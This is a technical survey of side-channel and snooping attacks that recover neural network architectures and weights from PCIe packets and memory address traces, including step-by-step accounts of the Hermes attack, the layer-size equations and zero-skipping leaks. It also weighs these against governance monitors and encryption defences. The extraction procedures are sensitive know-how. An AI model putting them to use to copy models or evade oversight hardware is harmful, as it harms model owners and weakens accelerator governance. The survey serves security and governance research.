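# Reconstructing neural network architectures from PCIe and memory-bus traffic

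## What passes between a host, an AI accelerator and its memory

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, most of them multiplications of large arrays of numbers. Developers usually run one on an accelerator, a chip that performs many such operations at the same time. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A host computer's processor (the CPU) prepares the work and sends it to the GPU. Device memory, which sits on chips separate from the GPU's processor, holds the numbers the GPU is working on. Data therefore moves along wires outside that processor throughout a computation. Security researchers have recorded this traffic, or timed the delays it causes, and worked out from it how many layers a network has, how large they are and, in some cases, the learned numbers inside them.

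An attacker trying to copy someone else's model needs detailed information about its architecture, because copied weights don't fit if one layer has the wrong width. A governance monitor, a device or process that checks whether an accelerator's operator follows agreed rules, needs less detail. It may need only a yes or no answer about whether the operator's claim is true, for instance that a machine only answers queries and never trains.

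### The path of one inference

*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual layout, in which Peripheral Component Interconnect Express (PCIe) connects the CPU to the GPU and each processor reaches its own memory over a separate bus. The CPU uses DDR memory, and the GPU uses GDDR, a type of memory made for graphics cards.

An inference is one run of a trained network on new data, such as a photograph to classify or a sentence to continue. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest form, in which a GPU program copies its input to device memory, launches the computation and copies the result back. Software must load the model first. For a language model, *Tangram* (2025) describes moving the parameters into device memory in parallel chunks to use as much of the PCIe bandwidth as possible. Loading is usually the largest transfer over the link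 and normally happens only once, at start-up, so an observer who connects later misses it.

Unlike models that fit in GPU memory, larger models need some of their weights sent across PCIe repeatedly. *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (2026) examines machines on which Hugging Face's Accelerate library keeps the weights that don't fit in host memory and transfers them on demand. These transfers account for most of the running time. An observer who began monitoring the link late would have another chance to see those weights.

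The inputs, such as an image or the numbered word fragments (tokens) of a prompt, come next and are small by comparison. The CPU then launches kernels, which are programs compiled for the GPU. Their code also has to cross PCIe before they can run. The host controls these steps by sending commands. Zhu and colleagues found that each command consists of a header, which gives its type and the size of its data, followed by the data. One type of command moves data and another launches a kernel. The commands don't identify layers, because the CPU has already chosen the kernels each layer needs.

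A layer may run as one kernel or many. Hu and colleagues found that VGG, an image classifier, used different kernels for the same kind of layer at different points in the network, because NVIDIA's library has several ways to compute a convolution (an operation that slides small filters across an image). Each kernel consists of many thread blocks, often thousands for a language model, with hundreds active at a time (*BOOST*, 2026). The GPU's own scheduler assigns these blocks, so PCIe traffic shows little about them beyond the time the kernel takes to finish. CUDA Graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's programming platform, lets software record a sequence of kernels once and replay it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses this feature to measure how much time the CPU spends on separate launches. Replay probably leaves an observer of PCIe with fewer launches to time, which makes reconstruction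 harder for any method that relies on them.

While kernels run, the heaviest traffic is between the GPU and its device memory. A kernel reads its layer's weights and the previous layer's output, then writes its own output for the next kernel to read. Reading data that was written earlier creates a read-after-write dependency, which shows which operation feeds which. On-chip caches absorb part of this traffic, so the memory bus carries an incomplete record. Hu and colleagues give this as one reason exact layer sizes are hard to recover on a GPU.

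A language model repeats the cycle for every token it produces. After a first pass over the prompt (prefill), it generates tokens one by one (decode), storing intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. It rereads its weights at each step. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* puts the memory traffic at about 13.16 GB per token, or 28 blocks of roughly 470 MB each, nearly all of it weights. The KV cache adds only 4.2 MB per block at a context of 2,048 tokens, but its share grows with the length of the text. At the end of a step, the accelerator may only have to return the number of the chosen token, a few bytes, across PCIe, so PCIe can be almost idle while the memory bus is busy.

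### Inside a PCIe packet

PCIe works much like a computer network. Each card has its own wires to a switch or to the host, and data travels in packets. Transaction packets carry reads and writes, and each has a header of three or four 32-bit words and often a payload. Xillybus (2012), which makes a PCIe component for chip designers, gives a worked example in which the CPU, in effect, writes the value 12345678 to address fdaff040 on a device and then reads it back. Both numbers are hexadecimal, so each digit stands for four bits.

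| Packet | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 40000001 | 0000000f | fdaff040 | 12345678 |
| Read request | 00000001 | 00000c0f | fdaff040 | none |
| Completion | 4a000001 | 01000004 | 00000c40 | 12345678 |

The first word holds the packet's type and, in its last digits, the length, here one word of data. In the read request, the second word holds the sender's identifier (0000, the host), a tag (0c) and a code for which bytes to read. In the completion, the second word holds the device's identifier (0100) and the number of bytes, and the third repeats the host's identifier and the tag. AMD's *Completer Request Descriptor Formats* divides these identifiers into bus, device and function numbers, so a readable header also shows which card took part.

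The sender uses the tag to match completions to requests, because it can have many requests open at once (32 by default in the version of the standard that Xillybus describes) and their completions can arrive out of order. An observer also has to match them, because the request contains the full address but no data, while the completion contains the data but only the lowest bits of the address. A write needs no completion, so the sender continues without waiting for one.

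Devices can also send requests. With direct memory access (DMA), a GPU reads the host's memory itself, so data often reaches the GPU as completions to its own requests. Zhu and colleagues worked from these completion packets.

A large transfer becomes a great many packets. The standard allows payloads of up to 4,096 bytes, as *In-Network Memory Access* (2025) notes, but Neugebauer, Antichi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding PCIe performance for end host networking*, put the typical limit at 256 or 512. Their model gives the traffic when a device reads *s* bytes from the host, where *R* is the most that one request can ask for, *M* is the largest payload and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

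- bytes sent as requests = ⌈*s*/*R*⌉ × 24
- bytes returned as completions = ⌈*s*/*M*⌉ × 20 + *s*

The 24 and the 20 are the bytes of header and framing on each packet. With *R* at 512 and *M* at 256, a transfer of 1,048,576 bytes takes 2,048 requests and 4,096 completions, and the returning traffic is 1,130,496 bytes, 7.8 per cent more than the data itself. Anyone who knows the limits can reverse the calculation to estimate the size of a transfer from a byte count. The estimate is approximate because reads that start at unaligned addresses can produce extra packets, which the model leaves out.

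The payload is the content of a transfer, such as weights, inputs, kernel code or results. Link metadata is what an observer can learn without reading the payload, namely the transfer's size, timing and direction, and any header fields that remain readable. In the write packet above, the first three words are metadata and the fourth is payload, so encrypting only the payload leaves the first three words exposed. The same division exists in the software above the link. NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to protect data from the host's owner or operator through hardware isolation and encryption. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of this system, found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of messages between its driver and the GPU but leaves the metadata of the message queues unencrypted.

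### What an observer can try to recover

A network's architecture consists of its layers, their types and dimensions, and the connections between them. Its parameters are the numbers it has learned, mainly weights and biases. Training hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, are settings that control how it learns. The literature uses "hyperparameter" loosely. Zhu and colleagues define hyperparameters as training settings but also apply the term to a layer's stride and filter size, which Hu and colleagues count as architecture. Counting them as architecture is more helpful here, because stride affects every inference, whereas the learning rate is not used after training. Zhu and colleagues say their method cannot capture the learning rate.

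A layer's architecture fixes its number of parameters, so the size of a transfer over the link is evidence about the layer it belongs to. A convolution with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights, or 294,912 bytes at four bytes each. A transfer of that size fits this layer and one with 128 input channels and 64 output channels equally well. An observer needs other evidence to choose between them, such as the order of operations or the size of the neighbouring layers.

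Some studies attempt reconstruction, which means recovering an architecture that need not be on any list the observer has. Others attempt closed-set identification, which means choosing which of a known list of models or workloads produced a trace. Closed-set identification is much easier, and an accuracy figure for it means little without the length of the list, since blind guessing among four candidates is right a quarter of the time. A method that must always pick from its list will give a wrong answer for any model outside it, so it is useless to an attacker trying to recover a custom design. It could be enough for a monitor that only has to tell two declared workloads apart, provided that the operator runs nothing else.

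### Where an observer can stand

Software on the host has access to the most information, because the CPU chooses the kernels and issues every command. NVIDIA's profiling tools list the kernels by name with their timings. Confidential computing hides much of this from the machine's owner. On NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU, it encrypts commands and kernels before they cross PCIe and disables the performance counters, which could otherwise serve as a side channel (an observable by-product of computation that reveals information).

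GPUs in the same server may share a switch or another part of the path to the host, so a large transfer by one can slow the other's transfers. A program on a neighbouring GPU cannot read the victim GPU's packets, so it times its own transfers and has to infer from the delays when the victim was active and roughly how much data it moved.

An observer with physical access can put a protocol analyser between host and GPU, as Zhu and colleagues did with a commercial instrument, and log every packet. If the link is unencrypted, the log includes the payloads. Even without the payloads, it shows the sizes of copies and when each kernel launches and finishes, according to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), an early version of *DeepSniffer*. The interval between launch and finish is the kernel's running time. Governance hardware placed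 on the external link would be in the same position as the analyser.

The remaining place to probe is the memory bus, where an observer can record an address trace, a timed list of the locations that the GPU read or wrote. The observer can then derive the volume of reads and writes and the read-after-write dependencies. Hu and colleagues assume that their attacker sees addresses but not data, so encrypting the stored values would not stop the attack. They add that addresses are easier to capture than data because GDDR5 address signals run at a lower frequency. Researchers have solved for layer sizes directly from the address traces of simpler, dedicated accelerators.

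Whether anyone can attach such a probe depends on how the manufacturer mounted the memory. GDDR chips sit beside the GPU on the graphics card and connect to it through ordinary circuit-board wiring. Rambus, a designer of memory interfaces, gives an example in which four GDDR6 chips provide 256 GB per second. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets its speed from a far wider connection. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* counts more than 1,000 wires between one stack of HBM3E and the processor. That is too many for a circuit board, so they run through an interposer, a separate layer inside the package. The H100's 80 GB of HBM is in the same package as the GPU chip, with no exposed traces for a probe to touch.

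NVIDIA regards that memory as secure against "everyday physical attack tools" and leaves it unencrypted. This is the manufacturer's judgement about the cost and effort of an attack, and a well-equipped laboratory might still succeed. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory chips outside the package, and NVIDIA (2025) states in release notes that the card encrypts its transactions with them, but does not specify whether the encryption covers the addresses. Results from older cards with exposed, unencrypted memory therefore do not carry over to an H100.

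Servers with several GPUs also expose data on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between the cards. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for eight-GPU Hopper systems encrypts data crossing PCIe but not data crossing NVLink. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* acknowledges that a physical attacker could compromise NVLink traffic, but supposes that analysers for a proprietary link are harder to obtain than those for PCIe.

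## Copying a model from unencrypted PCIe traffic

An observer who can read every packet between a host and its GPU can copy the whole model. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with the Hermes attack, presented at USENIX Security in 2021.

Zhu and colleagues consider companies that sell a private AI model already installed on a device, such as a surveillance system or a self-driving car's computer, and charge the customer a yearly licence fee. The customer has physical access to the hardware and could stop paying the fee by copying the model. They assume that the vendor has secured the host, for example with disk encryption and Intel's SGX (which isolates a program from the rest of the machine), and that the GPU is equally secure. The PCIe link between the host and the GPU is unencrypted, so the customer attaches a protocol analyser to it.

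The captured traffic is hard to interpret. NVIDIA doesn't publish the format of its GPU commands, which in any case don't identify layers. A single inference can also produce millions of packets, of which only 1 to 2 per cent are useful. Zhu and colleagues therefore studied known models in an offline phase before attacking models they treated as unknown in an online phase.

### Building the database from known models

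To work out the command format, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly moved data they had created between the host and the GPU, then searched the captured packets for it. They found the header of the data-movement command this way, and found the header of the launch command similarly, by repeatedly launching kernels with arguments they had chosen.

A launch header is nine 32-bit words long. The third word is an address in GPU memory, the fifth is the size of the data in bytes, and the ninth is the type of command, which is 6D204860 for a kernel launch on NVIDIA's Kepler GPUs. These GPU command headers travel inside the payloads of PCIe packets, not in the packets' own headers, so encrypting the payloads hides them too.

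Zhu and colleagues next linked kernels to layers. A data-movement command carries a kernel's compiled code over PCIe and places it at an address in device memory. Each later launch command includes the address of the code it starts. They used these addresses to match every launch to its code, which gave them the code of every kernel in the order the GPU ran them. They then aligned this sequence with the output of nvprof, an NVIDIA profiling tool they could run on their own machine, to learn which layer each kernel belonged to. They stored the results in a table that maps a kernel's code to a layer type.

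A convolution can run on different kernels, so the table has several entries for it, including `implicit_convolve_sgemm` and the `winograd` kernels. Max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each patch, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each have their own kernel.

The last part of the database gives the position of each hyperparameter in a launch command. Zhu and colleagues ran layers whose settings they knew and searched the launch data for those values. A convolution's stride was 126 and 127 words from the start of the data on a GT 730, 123 and 124 words on a GTX 1080 Ti, and 120 and 121 words on an RTX 2080 Ti.

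An attacker therefore needs a separate set of positions for each type of GPU. The kernel table has a similar weakness, since a new version of NVIDIA's software could change the compiled code and prevent a match. Zhu and colleagues consider the code relatively stable because most developers use NVIDIA's standard libraries. The lookup would fail on custom kernels until the attacker found another way to identify them.

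### Rebuilding an unknown model from one capture

In the online phase, the attacker records PCIe traffic while the victim model classifies one image. The recording must include the transfers that carry the weights and kernel code, because the attacker copies the model from them.

The attacker must first put the packets in order. The GPU's read requests appear in the correct sequence, but their completions can arrive out of order. For example, the GPU may send request A with tag 7 and then request B with tag 8, but receive B's completion first. The attacker's program searches forward from each request for the completion with the same tag, gives it the request's place in the sequence, and then sorts the data by place. Searching forward avoids mismatches when the GPU reuses a tag later. If a request has several completions, they always arrive in order, so the program can join them together.

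The program then uses the database to find the commands it needs. One inference by an eight-layer handwritten-digit classifier produced 1,077,756 data packets on the GT 730, but only about 20,000 were useful. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rest were largely from signals the CPU sent to initialise and synchronise the GPU.

A long command can take thousands of packets, with unrelated ones mixed in. A gap in memory addresses between one packet and the next may mean that the next packet is unrelated, or that the command's data continues in a separate stretch of physical memory. When the program meets a gap, it looks a limited distance ahead for a packet that continues from the old address. If it finds one, it discards everything in between as noise. Otherwise, it treats the gap as part of the command. It stops once it has collected the number of bytes specified in the command header.

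The launch commands show how the layers connect, because each one includes the addresses that its kernel reads from and writes to. When one kernel writes to an address and another later reads from it, the program connects them. If the software copied the data elsewhere in the meantime, the program follows the copy. It then replaces each kernel with its layer type from the database. This works for networks with branches as well as for simple chains of layers.

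The program then reads most of the hyperparameters, including stride and filter size, from the positions it learned offline. It infers others from the presence of a kernel. For example, a launch of `BiasNCHWKernel` shows that the layer adds a bias.

The program finds the weights by working backwards from the kernel that uses them, because the software often copies weights to a second location in GPU memory and the kernel reads them from there. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a kernel reads its data from address 00130C01. An earlier command had copied that data from 00512D01, and a data-movement command before that had filled 00512D01 from the host. The weights are in the data-movement command's payload.

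Larger models complicate this search because their software reuses addresses, so an address that holds one layer's weights may hold another's moments later. The program records when each set of data arrived and when a command copied it elsewhere, then uses those times to pick the set that was there at the right time.

The largest blocks of weights travel by another kind of command, which the software uses to load data in the background. Its header does not include the size of the data, so the program has to calculate it from the layer's dimensions. For a convolution, it uses the multiplication from the previous section and adds one bias per output channel. For a dense layer, in which every input connects to every output, it multiplies the number of inputs by the number of outputs and adds one bias per output. If the program misread the number of channels, it would also cut the weights off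 in the wrong place.

### Results on three graphics cards

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on three consumer cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti, one at a time over PCIe 3.0, using a Teledyne LeCroy Summit T3-16 analyser. The victims were public, pre-trained image classifiers, and the attack used no information about their layers. One recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other two, VGG16 and ResNet-20, sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. ResNet-20 has shortcuts that carry a layer's output past later layers.

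| Model | Layers | Parameters | Launch commands | Minutes to reconstruct | Accuracy of original and copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 544,522 | 139–216 | 5–11 | 98.25% |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 628–903 | 11–17 | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 | 72 | 274,442 | 886–1,011 | 6–10 | 91.45% |

The ranges cover the three cards. Each accuracy figure comes from 10,000 test images, so a match to two decimal places means the same number of correct answers. Two models with different weights could tie by chance, but all nine copies matched their originals, which seems very unlikely unless the attack recovered the weights correctly.

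The copies differ from the originals in two ways, neither of which affects their outputs. They lack dropout layers, which randomly ignore some of a network's values during training and do nothing during inference. They also list every activation function, such as ReLU, as a separate layer, even where the original developer made it a setting of another layer.

Total traffic can be a misleading guide to a model. On all three cards, the 72-layer ResNet produced fewer completion packets than the 8-layer digit classifier. Both models have at most a couple of megabytes of weights, so overhead outweighed the difference between them. The number of launch commands was a better guide to depth, because it rose with the number of layers on every card.

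The analyser had too little memory to record the traffic of some large models. It had 8 GB, half for each direction. Zhu and colleagues report that traffic towards the GPU would slightly exceed 4 GB for a version of VGG16 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, even though the model itself takes up only about 500 MB. They propose using an analyser with 64 GB, or recording different parts of the model on separate runs and joining them. The second option requires accurate timing and a way to recover later layers without the data from earlier ones.

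Zhu and colleagues expect the method to work on other accelerators once an attacker has rebuilt the database. They also expect it to cope with several programs sharing a GPU, because each program sends its commands through its own channel. They tested neither case. The method also assumes that every layer runs on the GPU, since a layer that runs on the CPU sends no commands across the link.

### What the attack took from payloads

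Almost everything the attack recovered came from reading the contents of packets.

| What the attacker needs | Evidence in the traffic | Payload or metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Layer types | Kernel code, matched with the database | Payload |
| Stride, filter size, number of filters | Arguments of launch commands | Payload |
| Connections between layers | Input and output addresses in launch commands | Payload |
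| Weights and biases | Contents of data-movement commands | Payload |
| Type and size of each command | GPU command headers | Payload |
| Correct order of the data | Order and tags of read requests | Metadata |
| Which packets belong together | Memory addresses in read requests | Metadata |

Hermes used the metadata to reassemble the contents, not to identify layers, and did not use timing. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes Hermes differently, as an attack that trains models to infer the architecture from packet sizes, sequences and time intervals. Zhu and colleagues, however, describe their method as looking up kernel code in a table and reading the weights directly. Hermes is therefore not evidence that an observer could copy a model from packet sizes and timing.

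The attack counts as reconstruction rather than closed-set identification because the complete network need not be known in advance, although its layer types must be. It can rebuild a new arrangement of familiar layers, but it cannot identify a kernel that is missing from the database.

A governance monitor with the same access could collect far more information than it needs. Training requires kernels that inference never uses, so the monitor could probably distinguish the two from the kernel code alone. But it would also collect the weights, and whoever controlled it could steal the model. An operator would have good reason to refuse such a monitor or insist on encrypting the link.

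### The overt-channel objection

In a footnote, the preprint of *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) calls Hermes "essentially an overt channel" that traffic encryption can mitigate, and argues that it should not count as a side-channel attack. Hermes reads the model directly as the host sends it to the GPU, rather than inferring it from a by-product such as timing.

The distinction mattered to Rakin and colleagues because they were claiming the first theft of weights through a side channel. Their method relies on Rowhammer, a fault in which repeatedly accessing rows of a memory chip flips bits in the row between them. Whether a bit flips depends on the data in the neighbouring rows, so an attacker who causes flips in their own memory can work out some of the victim's data. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine but doesn't need physical access to it. In the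 conference version of their paper, Rakin and colleagues accept that PCIe snooping has recovered parameters, but point out that it requires physical access and may not be practical against cloud services.

The overt-channel objection is right about what Hermes does and largely right about the remedy. Encryption would hide every item marked "payload" in the table above. Zhu and colleagues list it first among their defences, but note that ordinary GPUs of the time had no hardware for it. They also suggest disguising the commands, which they expect would make the attack harder without preventing it, and sending decoy commands from another process, which they believe an attacker could filter out by channel. Their other suggestions are changing the command headers dynamically, which would make reverse engineering much harder, and moving some layers to the CPU, which would slow the model down considerably.

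Newer data-centre GPUs such as the H100 can encrypt the link, but only if the operator turns on confidential computing. Jain and colleagues believe that most inference still runs without it. They infer this from the latency it adds, which they put at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, rather than from a count of deployments. Hermes remains relevant to any machine that leaves the link unencrypted. Needing physical access is also less of an obstacle for a governance monitor than for a thief, because the operator would have agreed to the monitor's installation.

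Encryption also leaves the sizes, timing and direction of transfers visible, as a later section explains. At best, these might reveal the architecture without the weights. Experiments by Rakin and colleagues suggest how useful that would be to a thief. They trained a substitute for a ResNet-18 image classifier, using its exact architecture and about 8 per cent of the training data. The substitute reached 73 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93 per cent for the original. Adding the weight bits they had stolen over 10 to 12 days raised its accuracy to about 89 per cent. Hiding the weights would therefore hinder a thief much more than a monitor checking what kind of model an operator is running, because the monitor doesn't need a working copy.

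### Attempts to repeat the attack since 2025

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for work from January 2025 onwards found no study that repeated Hermes with a physical analyser on a data-centre GPU or a language model. The searches did not cover the wider web or conference proceedings, so such a study may well exist.

The closest match was *CloakLM*, in which Jain and colleagues test ways to protect models from theft. They used NVIDIA L40S data-centre cards but did not have the hardware to intercept PCIe traffic, so they modified the software to log the order, size and timing of every transfer, then used the log to generate the packets an analyser would have captured. They report exactly reconstructing a small two-class image classifier from this simulated traffic. They ran Llama and Qwen language models in other experiments but did not reconstruct any of them from PCIe traffic.

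Jain and colleagues' main defence against snooping is to load the layers in random order and place them at random addresses. In their simulated attack, this cut the copied classifier's accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. The original Hermes attack might still work, because Zhu and colleagues did not assume that layers arrive in order. They followed the addresses in each launch command back to the weights, and those addresses should still match after shuffling because the kernel needs them to find its data. Jain and colleagues consider launch commands as a way around their defence, but argue that language-model software mostly hides the order of launches by replaying recorded sequences. They do not report testing this against a capture of real packets.

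Other attacks on language models read GPU memory instead of capturing PCIe traffic. Jain and colleagues reassembled up to 11 GB of a Llama model's weights, or 16 of its layers, from a memory dump in about eight hours. They assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture and had at least one correct input-output pair for checking the result. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer to gain access to a GPU's memory, then compared simple statistics of the weights, such as their mean and the fraction equal to zero, with those of known models. This was enough to tell which of four candidate families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) a fine-tuned model came from.

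Repeating the attack on a language model would need much better recording equipment. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, before any overhead, while Zhu and colleagues' analyser could hold only 4 GB in one direction. Jain and colleagues measured a peak of 6 GB per second while loading weights, which would fill that 4 GB in under a second.

The database would also need changes, because Zhu and colleagues relied on each type of layer having its own kernels. In a language model, the same matrix-multiplication kernel may serve both the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, and the feed-forward layers, which process tokens individually. The attacker would have to tell the layers apart by their dimensions and connections, which would be even harder where developers had fused several operations into one kernel.

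## Solving for layer sizes from memory addresses on dedicated accelerators

Encrypting the data would have stopped the Hermes attack, but it doesn't hide memory addresses, because an ordinary memory chip needs a readable address for every read and write. *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) showed that an observer can work out most of a network's architecture from those addresses and their timing, even when the data is encrypted.

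The study used convolutional networks, which are built mainly from convolutions and usually process images. The networks ran on a dedicated accelerator, a chip designed only for this kind of computation. The observer can feed inputs to the accelerator and see the address, time and type (read or write) of every access to external memory, but not the data being read or written.

Dedicated accelerators produce unusually clean address traces. They process one layer at a time and keep unfinished results on the chip, so only a layer's inputs, weights and finished outputs cross the memory bus. Those don't fit on the chip. *DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) gives the typical on-chip buffer size as 100 to 500 KB, while the intermediate data for one layer of VGG16 takes up 1 to 6 MB. GPU traces are much noisier, so Hu and colleagues took a different approach in *DeepSniffer*.

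### Finding the layers in the trace

*Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, 2019) describes how to find the boundaries between layers in a memory trace. The first layer reads the input image and its own weights, then writes its output. Nothing reads that output until the second layer starts, so the first read-after-write dependency in the trace marks the boundary between the two layers. The next layer's output gives the next boundary in the same way.

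Between two boundaries, the observer counts three kinds of address:

- addresses that the layer writes, which hold its output
- addresses that it reads and that an earlier layer wrote, which hold its input
- addresses that it reads and that no layer ever writes, which hold its weights

Liu and colleagues assume that each number occupies one address. On real hardware, the observer would also have to know how many bytes each number takes up.

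The same dependencies show how layers connect. SqueezeNet, an image classifier, contains "fire modules" in which two convolutions read the output of a third, so the trace shows two later layers reading the same addresses. SqueezeNet also has shortcuts that skip modules, which appear as reads of data that a much earlier layer wrote.

Other clues can confirm a boundary. Each layer's weights sit in their own stretch of memory, so the addresses jump when a new layer begins. Che and Wang also measured different access rates, averaging 95 accesses per millisecond for convolutional layers and 32 for pooling layers. Within a layer, accelerators process the data in small tiles, in an order that repeats. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) applied a Fourier transform, which picks out repeating patterns, to the first layer of VGG16. The transform had three peaks, which matched the sizes of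 the three nested loops that the accelerator used to go through the tiles.

### The size equations

The observer now knows how many numbers each layer reads and writes, and has to find the dimensions that would produce those totals. Suppose that a layer's input is a square *w*<sub>in</sub> values wide with *d*<sub>in</sub> channels, its output is *w*<sub>out</sub> wide with *d*<sub>out</sub> channels, and its filters are *f* wide. Leaving out biases, the totals are:

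- input values = *w*<sub>in</sub>² × *d*<sub>in</sub>
- weights = *f*² × *d*<sub>in</sub> × *d*<sub>out</sub>
- output values = *w*<sub>out</sub>² × *d*<sub>out</sub>

The widths also depend on the stride *s*, which is how far the filter moves at each step, and the padding *p*, which is the number of extra values added on each side of the input. With ⌊ ⌋ meaning rounding down, the width after the convolution is:

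- *c* = ⌊(*w*<sub>in</sub> − *f* + 2*p*)/*s*⌋ + 1

If the layer has no pooling, *w*<sub>out</sub> equals *c*. Otherwise, the accelerator pools the result before writing it to memory, so the observer never sees *c*. Pooling follows the same rule as convolution, with its own patch width, stride and padding:

- *w*<sub>out</sub> = ⌊(*c* − *f*<sub>pool</sub> + 2*p*<sub>pool</sub>)/*s*<sub>pool</sub>⌋ + 1

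All of these values must be whole numbers, which rules out most combinations. Liu and colleagues add limits that hold for practical networks. For example, the stride is no larger than the filter, the padding is smaller than the filter, and the filter is at most half as wide as the input. The first layer's input is the image, whose size the observer knows, and each later layer's input must have the same dimensions as the previous layer's output.

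Dense layers are easier, because the trace gives their numbers of inputs and outputs directly.

### AlexNet's second layer

AlexNet is an image classifier with five convolutional layers. The second layer's input is 27 values wide and has 96 channels, and the trace shows 614,400 weights and 43,264 output values.

Dividing the weights by the 96 input channels gives *f*² × *d*<sub>out</sub> = 6,400. The output gives *w*<sub>out</sub>² × *d*<sub>out</sub> = 43,264. Dividing the second equation by the first and taking the square root gives *w*<sub>out</sub> = 2.6 × *f*. Since both widths are whole numbers, *f* must be a multiple of 5. It also can't exceed half of 27, so the filters are 5 × 5 or 10 × 10.

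| | 5 × 5 filters | 10 × 10 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Output channels | 256 | 64 |
| Stride and padding | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Width after convolution | 27 | 26 |
| Pooling | 3 × 3, stride 2 | None |
| Output width | 13 | 26 |
| Weights | 5² × 96 × 256 = 614,400 | 10² × 96 × 64 = 614,400 |
| Output values | 13² × 256 = 43,264 | 26² × 64 = 43,264 |
| Multiplications | 27² × 614,400 = 447,897,600 | 26² × 614,400 = 415,334,400 |

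The real AlexNet uses 5 × 5 filters, but the equations aren't enough to determine this. Doubling the widths of the filter and the output while dividing the number of output channels by four leaves the total numbers of filter weights and output values unchanged.

Timing can sometimes separate such solutions. A layer uses each weight once at every filter position, so it performs *c*² multiplications per weight, and a busy accelerator's running time is roughly proportional to the total number of multiplications. The totals for the two solutions in the table differ by only about 7 per cent, and Hua and colleagues keep both. Timing does rule out a third solution, with 5 × 5 filters, a stride of 2, padding of 1 and no pooling. It also gives an output width of 13 but needs 103,833,600 multiplications, less than a quarter of the real layer's total.

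### How many candidates remain

Hua and colleagues found 24 possible architectures for AlexNet. The first layer has two options, which differ only in padding and pooling. The second has the two options in the table, and each leaves one option for the third layer, whose input has to match the second layer's output. The fourth layer has one option and the fifth has six, so the total is 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 6 = 24.

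Three of the six options for the fifth layer have 3 × 3 filters and 1,024 output channels, which would need 3,538,944 weights, but the other three need 884,736. A single trace can't match both figures under the weight equation, so either the published values contain an error or Hua and colleagues applied a looser condition to this layer. Without the three larger options, AlexNet would have 12 candidates.

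To choose among the candidates, the attacker trains each one and compares their accuracy. The 24 candidates for AlexNet ranged from 46.5 to 58.8 per cent, and three beat the original's 57.3 per cent, so an attacker who picked the most accurate would have the wrong architecture. Liu and colleagues point out that this hardly matters to a thief, who would still have a network that classifies images well. It would matter more to a governance monitor checking a declared architecture, because the monitor could confirm that the architecture fits the trace but not that the operator was running it rather than one of the alternatives.

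SqueezeNet has more layers, so more combinations of layer configurations are possible. Hua and colleagues found nine possible configurations for its first layer, 12 for the fire modules and two for its last convolutional layer, so training every valid combination would take a lot of computation. But designers of large networks usually repeat the same building block. Assuming that all the fire modules are identical leaves one option each for the modules and the last convolutional layer, so only nine candidates remain. After three passes through the training data, compared with about 70 for the original, the candidates already differed widely in accuracy, so an attacker could discard the weaker ones early.

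Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on simulated traces from four networks with four to eight layers and found one to eight candidates for each. The seven-layer network had only one, so a deeper network doesn't always have more candidates.

### What skipped zeros reveal about weights and inputs

The size equations recover the architecture but not the weights, though memory writes can leak information about those too. ReLU often leaves many zeros in a layer's output, and some accelerators use the common technique of writing only the non-zero values to save memory traffic. The number of writes then depends on the output values as well as the layer's dimensions. Hua and colleagues showed that an observer who can choose the inputs and see the writes can use this to learn about the weights.

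Suppose the observer sends an image in which every pixel is zero except one, which has value *x*. An output value that depends on this pixel is then ReLU(*wx* + *b*), where *w* is the weight that multiplies the pixel and *b* is the filter's bias. The observer gradually raises *x* until a write appears or disappears. At that point *wx* + *b* = 0, so *w* = −*b*/*x*.

Repeating this for other pixels gives each weight in the filter as a multiple of the bias. An all-zero image shows whether the bias is positive, because only a positive bias produces a write. Che and Wang say that attackers may be able to recover the weights fully by varying the input in this way, but the equation gives only their ratio to the bias, so the scale of each filter remains unknown. Deeper layers should be harder to attack, because the attacker controls their inputs only through the layers before them.

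Skipped zeros can also reveal what users send to the network. *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (Wu, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who already has a copy of the network and wants to know how it classifies someone else's images. The attacker runs their own images through the copy, records the number of non-zero values in each output channel, and trains a second model to predict the class from those counts.

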